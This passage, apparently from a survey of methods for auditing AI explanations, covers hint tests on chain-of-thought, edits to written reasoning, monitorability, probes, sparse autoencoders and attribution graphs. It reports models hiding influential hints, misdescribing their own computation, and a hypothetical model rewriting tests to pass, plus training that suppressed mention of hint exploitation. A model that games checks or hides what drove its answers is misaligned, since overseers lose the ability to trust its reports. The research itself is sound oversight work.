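of the effect. That beats 46 of 50 random choices of two words, a win rate of 92 percent. If the testers fill the gaps with words from other reviews instead of closing them up, the same two words preserve only 0.39 and the win rate drops to 68 percent.

Basu and Chakraborty ran the comparison on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where attention had a win rate of 86.4 percent with deletion and 42.6 percent with replacement words. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the rates were almost equal, at 77.3 and 77.5 percent. In 5 of 28 comparisons for attention, the win rate passed 55 percent, the level they count as positive evidence, with one removal method but not the other. So attention weights can pick out words that matter,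 but an auditor cannot assume that they do.

With deletion, 18 of 56 win rates were below 50 percent. Most came from gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 worse than random, though a few, such as one of 49.6 percent, are hard to distinguish from chance. In the three models they checked, they also found no detectable correlation between the win rate and how closely the highlighted words matched those people had marked as important. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's point that readers cannot judge faithfulness by inspection.

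Other recent tests point to the same difficulty. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on how the tester removes text, so they can be compared only when the prompt is changed in the same way. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that one method may do better only because the test lets it keep more of the prompt, and adjusts for this. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and found that all the rival methods did much worse on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words.

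When a model writes several sentences before its answer, a fact in the prompt may affect the answer indirectly, by affecting an early sentence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) accounts for this by following the influence through the generated text. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this did better than scoring the direct effect alone in all 40 tests, by 11 percent on average. Both this paper and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* tested their own methods, on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

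### Asking the model what it relied on

Users of commercial models can seldom compute attributions, but they can ask the model which information it used and then remove that information. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) did this with eleven leading models in *Did the Model Use That?*. Each trivia question came with a user's suggested answer, and the model had to end its reply with a line naming whatever it had relied on. The researchers then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but repeated it in at most one of the four runs. They counted it as non-influential if the model had originally given a different answer, or if it repeated the suggested one in at least three runs. They excluded cases where the model repeated the suggested answer in exactly two runs.

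Four runs give a rough label. If a model follows the suggestion but would have given the same answer half the time without it, the test will label the suggestion influential in 31 percent of cases and non-influential in another 31 percent, and drop the remaining 38 percent.

Nine of the eleven models acknowledged only 1 to 31 percent of the suggestions that influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71 percent, but it also credited 65 percent of the suggestions that had made no difference. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 55 and 23 percent. Zhou and colleagues score each model by averaging the share of influential suggestions it acknowledges and the share of non-influential ones it correctly leaves out. GPT-5.5 has the highest score, (55 + 77) / 2 = 66 percent, and guessing gets 50.

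The researchers then trained four open models on their own answers, with the last line corrected to match the removal test. Scores rose to between 85 and 90 percent. A crude rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores 76 to 89 percent, because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it has influenced them. When the answer and the suggestion agree, the rule can't separate influence from coincidence, but the trained models still could. However, they were not reliable. Across several kinds of information, the trained Qwen3-8B was wrong in 339 of 2,121 cases, mostly because it confused agreeing with a source and depending on it. Training on user suggestions alone made models worse at reporting the influence of other sources.

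## Experiments on the reasoning that models write down

Zhou and colleagues asked models to name their sources in a line at the end of the reply. A chain of thought gives an auditor more text to examine than this line does. The model also writes it before the answer, so it may help produce the answer. Auditors can change the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions the change, or edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

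### The hint test

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question about inflation. The auditor asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model switches to C. If the chain of thought mentions the professor, it has named a factor that changed the answer. If it is a page of economics that happens to end at C, it has left that factor out. The usual measure is

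faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all answers that the hint changed

If the hint changes 40 of 200 answers and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25 percent. The other 160 answers don't count, because the hint made no difference to them.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one always came in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position but never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, and the models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers.

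In 2025 Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on twelve models with published weights and between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Every model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The five hints that added text changed 10,276 answers. The sixth only reordered the options and changed 186,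 so the table omits it. The table's last two columns give the percentage of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint, each according to a different classifier.

| Hint | Answers changed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search plus three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
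| A tag in the question marks this answer as the key | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The models' scores, as counted by Claude Sonnet 4, ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B scored 56.3 percent and OLMo-3.1-32B scored 81.0 percent, although both have 32 billion parameters.

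DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice the figure that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the classifier used a broader standard. The rate from a hint test therefore depends on the hints and the classifier as well as the model.

The test also assumes that the hint caused every switch to the hinted answer. Young ran each prompt once with sampling off, but almost any change in wording can change a model's answer, and some of the new answers will match the hint by chance. In those cases the hint had no influence for the model to report, so counting them makes the measured reporting rate too low. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt instead of the hint would show how often this happens. Repeated runs without the hint, like those of Zhou and colleagues, reduce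 the problem.

### What counts as a mention

A model might write "The professor thinks C, but let me check" and then derive C. A word search will count this as a mention of the professor's opinion. A stricter reader may object that the text presents the derivation as the reason for the answer, although the professor's opinion changed the answer.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 answers. One searched for 38 word patterns and found mentions in 74.4 percent. Another used the same search and passed the cases without a match to three language models, which voted, and this raised the rate to 82.6 percent. The third was Claude Sonnet 4, whose instructions were to accept a mention only if the answer depended on the hint, and it gave 69.7 percent. (The word-search figures need some care, since the rates that Young reports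 for the five hints average to about 82 percent, not 74.4.)

The two classifiers disagreed most on the professor hint. In 883 of 2,034 cases the voting classifier accepted the reasoning and Claude rejected it, while the reverse happened twice. They agreed in 56.5 percent of cases, compared with about 54 percent expected by chance given each classifier's overall acceptance rate. The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the voting classifier and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third.

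Young did not compare any of the classifiers with human judgments, so the study can't show which is most accurate. But the results do show that a difference of 10 or 20 points between two published rates may come entirely from using different classifiers.

### Editing the reasoning

A hint test detects what the reasoning leaves out, but it doesn't show whether the written steps affect the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by editing the steps that Claude models wrote. Suppose a model has to calculate inflation from a price index and writes: "The index rose from 125 to 130. 130 / 125 = 1.04. Inflation was 4 percent."

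| Edit | Example | Result if the answer depends on the meaning of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Cut the text after the first sentence and ask for the answer | The answer may change |
| Inserted mistake | Change 1.04 to 1.06 and let the model continue | The answer becomes 6 percent |
| Paraphrase | Reword the steps without changing their meaning | The answer stays the same |
| Filler text | Replace the steps with dots | The answer may change |

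Lanham and colleagues found that the effect of the written steps varied considerably from task to task.

An unchanged answer is hard to interpret. If a model still answers 4 percent after early stopping, it may have done the division internally. The deleted sentence could then have described the calculation correctly even though the calculation did not depend on it.

A filler test that replaces a model's reasoning with a shorter meaningless string removes computation as well as content, because every token the model writes gives it another pass through its layers. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) cites experiments in which meaningless strings preserved much of the benefit of reasoning on some tasks. If a tester replaces 300 tokens with three dots and the answer changes, the cause could be the lost computation rather than the lost content. Filler as long as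 the original reasoning would help to separate the two explanations.

Mehta used the simplest of these tests in the voting study described earlier, asking each question again and telling the model to give only the answer. The answer differed in 54 percent of cases for GPT-5.2, 44 percent for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26 percent for Gemini-3-flash.

Claude's figure rose to 89 percent when Mehta drew five reasoning texts per problem instead of one. The rise is more likely due to a measurement fault than a change in the reasoning, because the score is an average over single texts, and drawing more of them should leave it about the same. For example, the program could have failed to extract an answer from some replies and counted those failures as changed answers.

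### Easy and hard tasks

When a problem is easy for a model, the model may get the right answer whatever its written steps contain. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, inserted a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The model could ignore the mistake, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer.

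The table gives the percentage of edited runs in which the model followed the mistake. The figures in brackets are the model's accuracy on the same test set before any editing.

| Test set | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9 (86.5) | 12.4 (55.3) | 5.1 (38.5) |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 22.3 (74.8) | 62.8 (40.8) | 2.7 (52.4) |
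| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9 (57.9) | 65.5 (40.1) | 16.8 (20.2) |

In all three columns, the DeepSeek model follows more mistakes on the test sets where it is less accurate. This fits the pattern, although Jia and Mu describe the model as an exception. However, it follows far fewer mistakes than Llama at similar or lower accuracy. Its training in long reasoning may explain this, since such training can teach a model to check its steps.

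The type of mistake could also have caused the differences for Gemma. In the school problems, Jia and Mu had changed numbers and operations, but in the other two sets they had inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. They therefore tried false statements in the school problems, and Gemma followed only 6.5 percent of them. When they changed numbers in a hard arithmetic task, Gemma followed 64.5 percent of the changes. Across the academic subjects, which all had the same format and types of mistake, the rate ranged from 7.5 percent for high-school psychology to 53.7 percent for global facts.

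The exact rates are less certain. Two people checked a random sample and found that Gemma had followed the mistake in 24 percent of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44 percent in the study's own labels. The order of the test sets did not change, with 15 percent for academic subjects and none for school mathematics. It was much harder to decide whether the model had ignored a mistake or openly corrected it. The share of recoveries labelled as silent ranged from 4 to 89 percent, depending on the instructions given to the language model that sorted them.

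A further source of error is the choice of questions. Jia and Mu kept only those that the model had first answered correctly, and Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show how such a choice can alter a faithfulness rate. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right. After an edit to the reasoning, its answer changes as it should in 60 of those 80 and in 5 of the other 20. The rate is 75 percent for the problems it got right and 65 percent for all of them. Pan and Pan give the gap as

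gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Here A is 1 if the answer responds properly to the edit and 0 if not, and C is 1 if the original answer was right. In the example, the covariance is 0.60 − 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.08, and 0.08 / 0.80 gives the gap of 10 points. In 1,000 arithmetic tasks with GLM-5.3, the gap was 7.4 points. The remedy is to include the wrong answers, which requires knowing what the answer should be after the edit. Pan and Pan could compute this for arithmetic, but most questions in ordinary language have no reference answer.

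Some white-box evidence agrees with Jia and Mu's. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) inserted flawed steps into Qwen 3-4B's reasoning about whether a request was safe, and tracked how closely its activations aligned with a direction associated with safety. The flawed steps had lasting effects in hard cases and brief ones in easy cases. But Li and colleagues had defined hard cases as those where such edits damaged the model's performance, so a larger internal effect is unsurprising.

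An auditor who tests a model on easy problems therefore learns little about how much it relies on its written reasoning in hard ones. The same caution applies to the explanations models give for economic forecasts, discussed in the section on backtests.

### Judged and actual importance of steps

Readers of a long chain of thought tend to look for the step that settled the matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text reveals which step that was. They defined the importance of a step as

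importance = P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing from before the step)

To estimate these probabilities, they restarted the model 50 times from each point in the reasoning. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, in remarks that a reader would have had trouble telling apart. The first remark did not change the chance of reaching the same final answer. The second, about a possible error in the coordinates of one point, raised that chance from about 52 to about 94 percent, so that step has an importance of 0.42.

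Estimating a probability near one half from 50 restarts gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and a chain can have hundreds of steps. Du and colleagues therefore pooled estimates from neighbouring steps and counted a step as important only if it was at least 95 percent likely to have moved the probability by more than 10 points. In one set of mathematics answers from Qwen3-1.7B, only 1.8 percent of steps qualified.

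They then asked larger language models to find those steps from the text. The best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, did better than chance, but its score was only a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the estimates. Models trained for the task did better on reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Of the 0.5 percent of steps they ranked highest, 55 to 60 percent were important, compared with 8 to 16 percent for reasoning that led to a right answer. Wrong answers may be easier because the decisive step is often the final one, where the model states an answer that the earlier steps did not lead to.

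Du and colleagues also combined this measure with a hint test, using 100 descriptions of personal conflicts in which most readers thought the author was in the wrong. A hint that the author was not in the wrong raised Qwen3-1.7B's agreement with that view from 37 to 95 percent. The share of reasoning texts with at least one important step, meaning one that substantially changed the outcome, fell from 58 percent without the hint to 15 percent with it. Most texts written after a hint had no such step, even when they mentioned the hint.

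A step can score low on importance and still be necessary. If a model would write the same correct calculation on every run, the final answer is predictable before the calculation starts, so the calculation scores zero, even though the answer might be wrong without it. The main experiments also used models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a model's written reasoning leaves out a hint the model used. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the text must disclose all the critical causes, and the reasoning must follow proper standards, such as those of logic. Leaving out the hint violates at least the third condition. They also describe models that correct their own mistakes without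 comment. In one example, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 but later uses the correct length, 13, when adding up the sides, so following the written steps would not lead to the model's answer.

Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chains of thought to see how much researchers rely on such text. In 21.7 percent of the papers, a central claim about the method or its safety depended on the text reflecting the model's computation. The figure depends on how accurately GPT-4o classified the excerpts, but it suggests that the dispute has practical consequences.

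In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that a text can be incomplete without being unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many layers and positions, so any account of it in sentences must omit some of it. They ran the hint test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and in every setting it classified at least 80 percent of the reasoning texts as unfaithful. They then ran two other tests on these texts.

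One test replaces the written reasoning with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 percent. The other test trains a model to forget one step of its reasoning and checks whether the answer it gives without any reasoning changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts that could be tested contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Both results support the view that reasoning can affect the answer even if it never mentions the hint. They do not show that the text gives a good account of the causes, because the first test has the problem with lost computation described above, and a whole text passes the second if a single step affects the answer.

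Zaman and Srivastava also drew many reasoning texts per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint. With 16 texts and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90 percent for Gemma 3 4B and below 50 percent for the other two models. For hints hidden in tags or visual markers, drawing more texts barely raised the chance. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model that mentions the hint in only 10 percent of its texts still has about an 81 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16. A user usually reads one text, which has a 90 percent chance of leaving the hint out.

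Their strongest point is that a hint can act through reasoning that doesn't mention it. Suppose a hint suggests that inflation was 6 percent, and the model then misreads an index value in a way that produces 6. The hint affects the answer through the misreading, and correcting the misreading might restore the right answer. An auditor would learn something from this text about which written steps the answer depends on, but not about why the model misread the value.

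The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both recommend checking written reasoning with other methods. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all such reasoning is faithful, and Barez and colleagues do not require it to report every internal computation. They still disagree about whether a text that omits a decisive cause counts as faithful. Under the definition used here, which requires an explanation to name the factors that produced the output, such a text is at best partly faithful. Some accounts are also wrong about what they do include, such as one model's description of how it adds two numbers, which the next section examines.

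Du and colleagues cite 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues, who found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task. Wang argues that reasoning takes place mainly in the activations and that the text gives a partial view of it, but makes an exception for systems that have to work through explicit steps. If a model writes a program and other software runs it to get the answer, the program is part of the cause of that answer, but it may not show why the model wrote that program rather than another.

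### Monitorability

An auditor looking for one kind of behaviour may not need a full explanation. Monitorability is a reader's ability to detect a given behaviour from the text. For example, a model asked to repair some software might write a long and partly invented justification that includes its plan to change the tests so that they pass. The explanation is unfaithful overall, but a reader can still catch the cheating. If the text correctly named most of the causes but left out the change to the tests, it would be useless to this reader.

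In an experiment that Young summarises, Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6 percent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of the helpful ones. A reader could therefore have found nearly all the harmful influences in its reasoning, even though that reasoning was a poor guide to what had influenced the answers in general.

Measuring monitorability requires counting false alarms as well as detections. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor flags 18 of those runs and 49 (5 percent) of the 980 honest ones. The monitor catches 90 percent of the cheating, but 49 of its 67 flags are false alarms.

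Whether a reader can detect a hint's influence also depends on which text they can see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related words separately in the reasoning and the visible answer of 10,506 replies that had followed a misleading hint. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 percent of replies, in both texts in 32.4 percent, only in the answer in 0.5 percent and in neither in 11.8 percent. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93 percent of the reasoning texts contained them, but none of the 819 answers did. These figures probably overstate how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint, because the search included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in thousands of tokens of reasoning for other reasons. Still, a user who sees only the answer would miss most of the evidence in the reasoning.

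Training can remove that evidence too. When Chen and colleagues rewarded models for exploiting hints during training, the models did so more often but mentioned it in less than 2 percent of cases. In September 2026, OpenAI stated in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* that monitorability had decreased. Testers therefore need to recheck a monitor on each later model, even if it worked on an earlier one, using runs where they already know whether the behaviour occurred.

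## Interventions on activations: features and circuits

Researchers with white-box access can look for the causes of an answer in the model's activations instead of its written reasoning. They can also change an activation while the model runs and see whether the answer changes, much as an auditor changes one fact in a prompt. This second step is needed because a network can contain information it doesn't use, as Bau pointed out.

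### Superposition

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes the information at each position separately. The numbers computed inside the MLP are its neurons. Many of them respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher can't tell from a high value which of those things is present. This limits the simplest approach, which would be to read the network one neuron at a time.

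The usual explanation is superposition, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe as representing more concepts than there are neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction, which is a particular combination of the two numbers:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
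|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1 | 0 |
| Football | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Multiplying a concept's two numbers by the matching numbers in the activation and adding the results gives the concept's strength. For a text about inflation alone, the activation is (1, 0), so inflation scores 1 and the other two concepts score −0.5, which later layers can treat as zero. But a researcher who sees only that neuron 1 is at −0.5 can't tell whether the text is about football or rain. For a text about inflation and football, the activation is the sum of their two rows, (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts score about 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well only if the concepts seldom occur together.

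Sengupta and colleagues caution that a neuron with several meanings does not prove superposition, because other ways of mixing concepts can produce the same pattern. Some neurons are also readable. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of early work at Anthropic, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis about what a neuron represents for 35 percent of the MLP neurons in an ordinary model. Changing the architecture raised this to 60 percent, but may have made the remaining concepts harder to find.

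### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for one chosen concept in all the numbers of an activation at once. Suppose an economist wants to know whether a layer registers that prices are rising. She collects the layer's activations for 1,000 news items, half of which report rising prices, and fits a formula that separates the two halves:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the activation, w is a list of fitted weights, b is a fitted constant, and w·x is the sum of each weight times the matching entry of x. For example, if the activation is (1.0, 0.5), the weights are (2, −1) and b = −0.5, then w·x + b = 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and p is 0.73.

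Probes became popular between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to check whether activations contained information such as word class and sentence length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, advises care in drawing conclusions from finding information in a network. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so a probe can usually separate 1,000 examples perfectly even if their labels are random. An economist training a probe to detect rising prices therefore has to test it on new items. Even then, if most items about rising prices mention oil, the probe may be detecting oil instead.

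A probe that passes these checks shows that the information is there. To find out whether the model uses it, the economist can remove it and see what happens to the forecast. This is called ablation. For a probe, it means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along w:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

In the example, w·x is 1.5 and w·w is 5, so x′ = (1.0, 0.5) − 0.3 × (2, −1) = (0.4, 0.8). This makes w·x′ zero, so the probe gives the same reading for every text. If the model's inflation forecasts barely change, they probably did not depend on this direction, although the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. If they do change, they depended on something along that direction, which could still be oil.

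Steering instead adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. The economist could add a multiple of w to the activations for a text about stable prices and see whether the forecast rises. A large enough addition produces activations that no real text would produce, so steering can show that the model responds to a direction without showing that the direction affects its ordinary answers.

### What to put in place of the removed values

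Ablation can mislead too. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B questions such as whether the capital of a country was Paris or Stockholm, and picked twelve neurons that had a large effect on the margin, the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. Setting these neurons to zero cut the margin by 27 percent, while setting twelve random neurons to zero did almost nothing. The effect also held for rephrased questions and ten new ones. By the usual standards, the neurons looked like part of the mechanism that recalls capitals.

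Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12, so they are very unlikely to have encoded the name of a particular capital. The model depended on a roughly constant signal from them, and setting them to zero removed that signal. A comparison with random neurons would not have revealed this.

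Ablation can also understate a component's importance. Yavuz cites earlier experiments in which later layers compensated for the loss of an earlier one, so a small change in the answer does not prove that the component was unused.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only the concepts that someone has thought of and collected examples for. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of concepts from a large collection of activations, without labels. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list f, which gives the strength of each feature, and its decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂:

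f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices W and the constants b come from training, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. Suppose x is (4, 3.1), the constants are zero, and the available features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The first two features, with strengths 4 and 3.1, reproduce x exactly. The third alone, with strength 5, gives (4, 3), a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01. If λ is 0.1, the total is 0.1 × 7.1 = 0.71 for the first two features and 0.01 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.51 for the third. Training therefore favours the single feature, despite its small error.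 Using few features makes the result readable, because a person can look at the texts where one feature is strongest and propose a name for it.

How specific each feature is depends partly on how many features there are. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that a model completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word came next. They also describe how a specific feature can take over part of a general one, so that the general feature represents something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". A researcher who ablates the general feature may then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

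An active feature, like a successful probe, shows only that information is present. Researchers test whether the model uses that information by subtracting the feature's contribution from the activation, or adding more of it, while leaving the rest unchanged. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes steering Llama-3-8B in this way.

Comparisons in 2025 went against the early hope that sparse autoencoders would also be the best way to detect a known concept. In March of that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes on raw activations detected harmful requests better than probes on sparse autoencoder features, especially for kinds of request missing from the training examples. The team therefore decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, cite two further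 studies from 2025 and conclude that methods trained on labelled examples often do better. An auditor who already knows what to look for should therefore probably start with a probe. These comparisons are weaker evidence about finding something nobody had thought to look for, which a probe can't do. The section on blind trials describes tests closer to that task.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how one feature leads to another on a single prompt, which neither a probe nor a sparse autoencoder shows. The result is drawn as an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues describe the method, and Lindsey and colleagues apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024.

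The method works on a copy of the model in which more readable parts, called cross-layer transcoders, replace the MLPs. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reproduces an activation, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using only a few active features. "Cross-layer" means that a feature reading from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training again balances the reconstruction error against a penalty on active features. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

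Errors build up when this replacement model runs by itself, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They add back the difference between the original MLP outputs and the transcoder's version, and they copy the attention shares from the original model. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. With the attention shares fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

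influence of s on t = strength of s × weight from s to t

The influences on a later feature t add up, and t becomes active if the total passes its threshold. Suppose a feature for "ends in 6" has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.4 to t, and a feature for "ends in 9" has a strength of 1.5 and a weight of 0.6. The total is 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. If the threshold is 1, t is active. Without "ends in 6", the total would be 0.9 and t would be inactive, so the graph predicts that ablating "ends in 6" should turn t off.

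A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A program removes the less influential ones. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour the graph accounts for. Researchers then label the remaining features and merge those that play the same role.

Researchers adjust the corrected copy so that its output matches the original's, so the match doesn't show whether both models reach that output in the same way. They therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland,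 the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have produced another state's capital.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Addition is a good test case because the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph showed several paths working in parallel. One path computed the last digit: features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" led to a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which led to "the sum ends in 5". Other paths estimated the size of the sum at low or moderate precision, combining something near 36 with something near 60 to get "the sum is near 92". Late in the network, the paths combined to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

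Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time, which is a stronger change than setting them to zero.

| Features reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | Last-digit path suppressed, size path mostly intact, answer 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | Last-digit path suppressed, size path mostly intact, answer 91 |
| "About 30" or "about 59" | Size path suppressed, last-digit path intact |
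| "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | Answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| "Sum ends in 95" | Answers spread over a wider range |

The separation between the paths is the strongest result here. When the path for the last digit was damaged, the size of the sum stayed roughly right, and when the path for size was damaged, the last digit did not change. The particular wrong answers are weaker evidence. Adding 9 to 9 would explain the last digit of 98, but the same explanation fails in the second test, where the answer should have been 92 because 6 plus 6 is 12. Ameisen and colleagues also warn against reading much into these numbers.

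The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. In one, the model had to complete a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence than the table of reversals because the researchers could predict the new last digit.

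They also asked the model how it had reached 95. It replied with the method taught in school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The attribution graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, including the estimate of the sum's size, and the researchers concluded that the model had not described what it did. The model was right that 6 and 9 determine the final 5, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to add from whatever made its answers right in training, and learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, so nothing in training forced its explanation to match its method.

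The graph is incomplete, so it may miss a carrying step. But the explanation also omits the estimate of the sum's size, which the interventions showed affects the answer. By the definition used here, the explanation is plausible but at best partly faithful.

### Limits of the 2025 graphs

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter. Ameisen and colleagues report several measurements that help to explain why it was not more:

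| Measurement | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of the largest transcoder | 18-layer research model | 11.5 percent |
| Reconstruction error of the largest transcoder | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7 percent |
| Uncorrected replacement model picks the same next token | 18-layer research model | 50 percent of prompts |

The last figure comes from fairly hard prompts, because the researchers kept only those the original model answered correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. On some prompts, the error hides everything of interest. When a user hid a request for malicious software in scrambled capital letters, the model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show what triggered the refusal.

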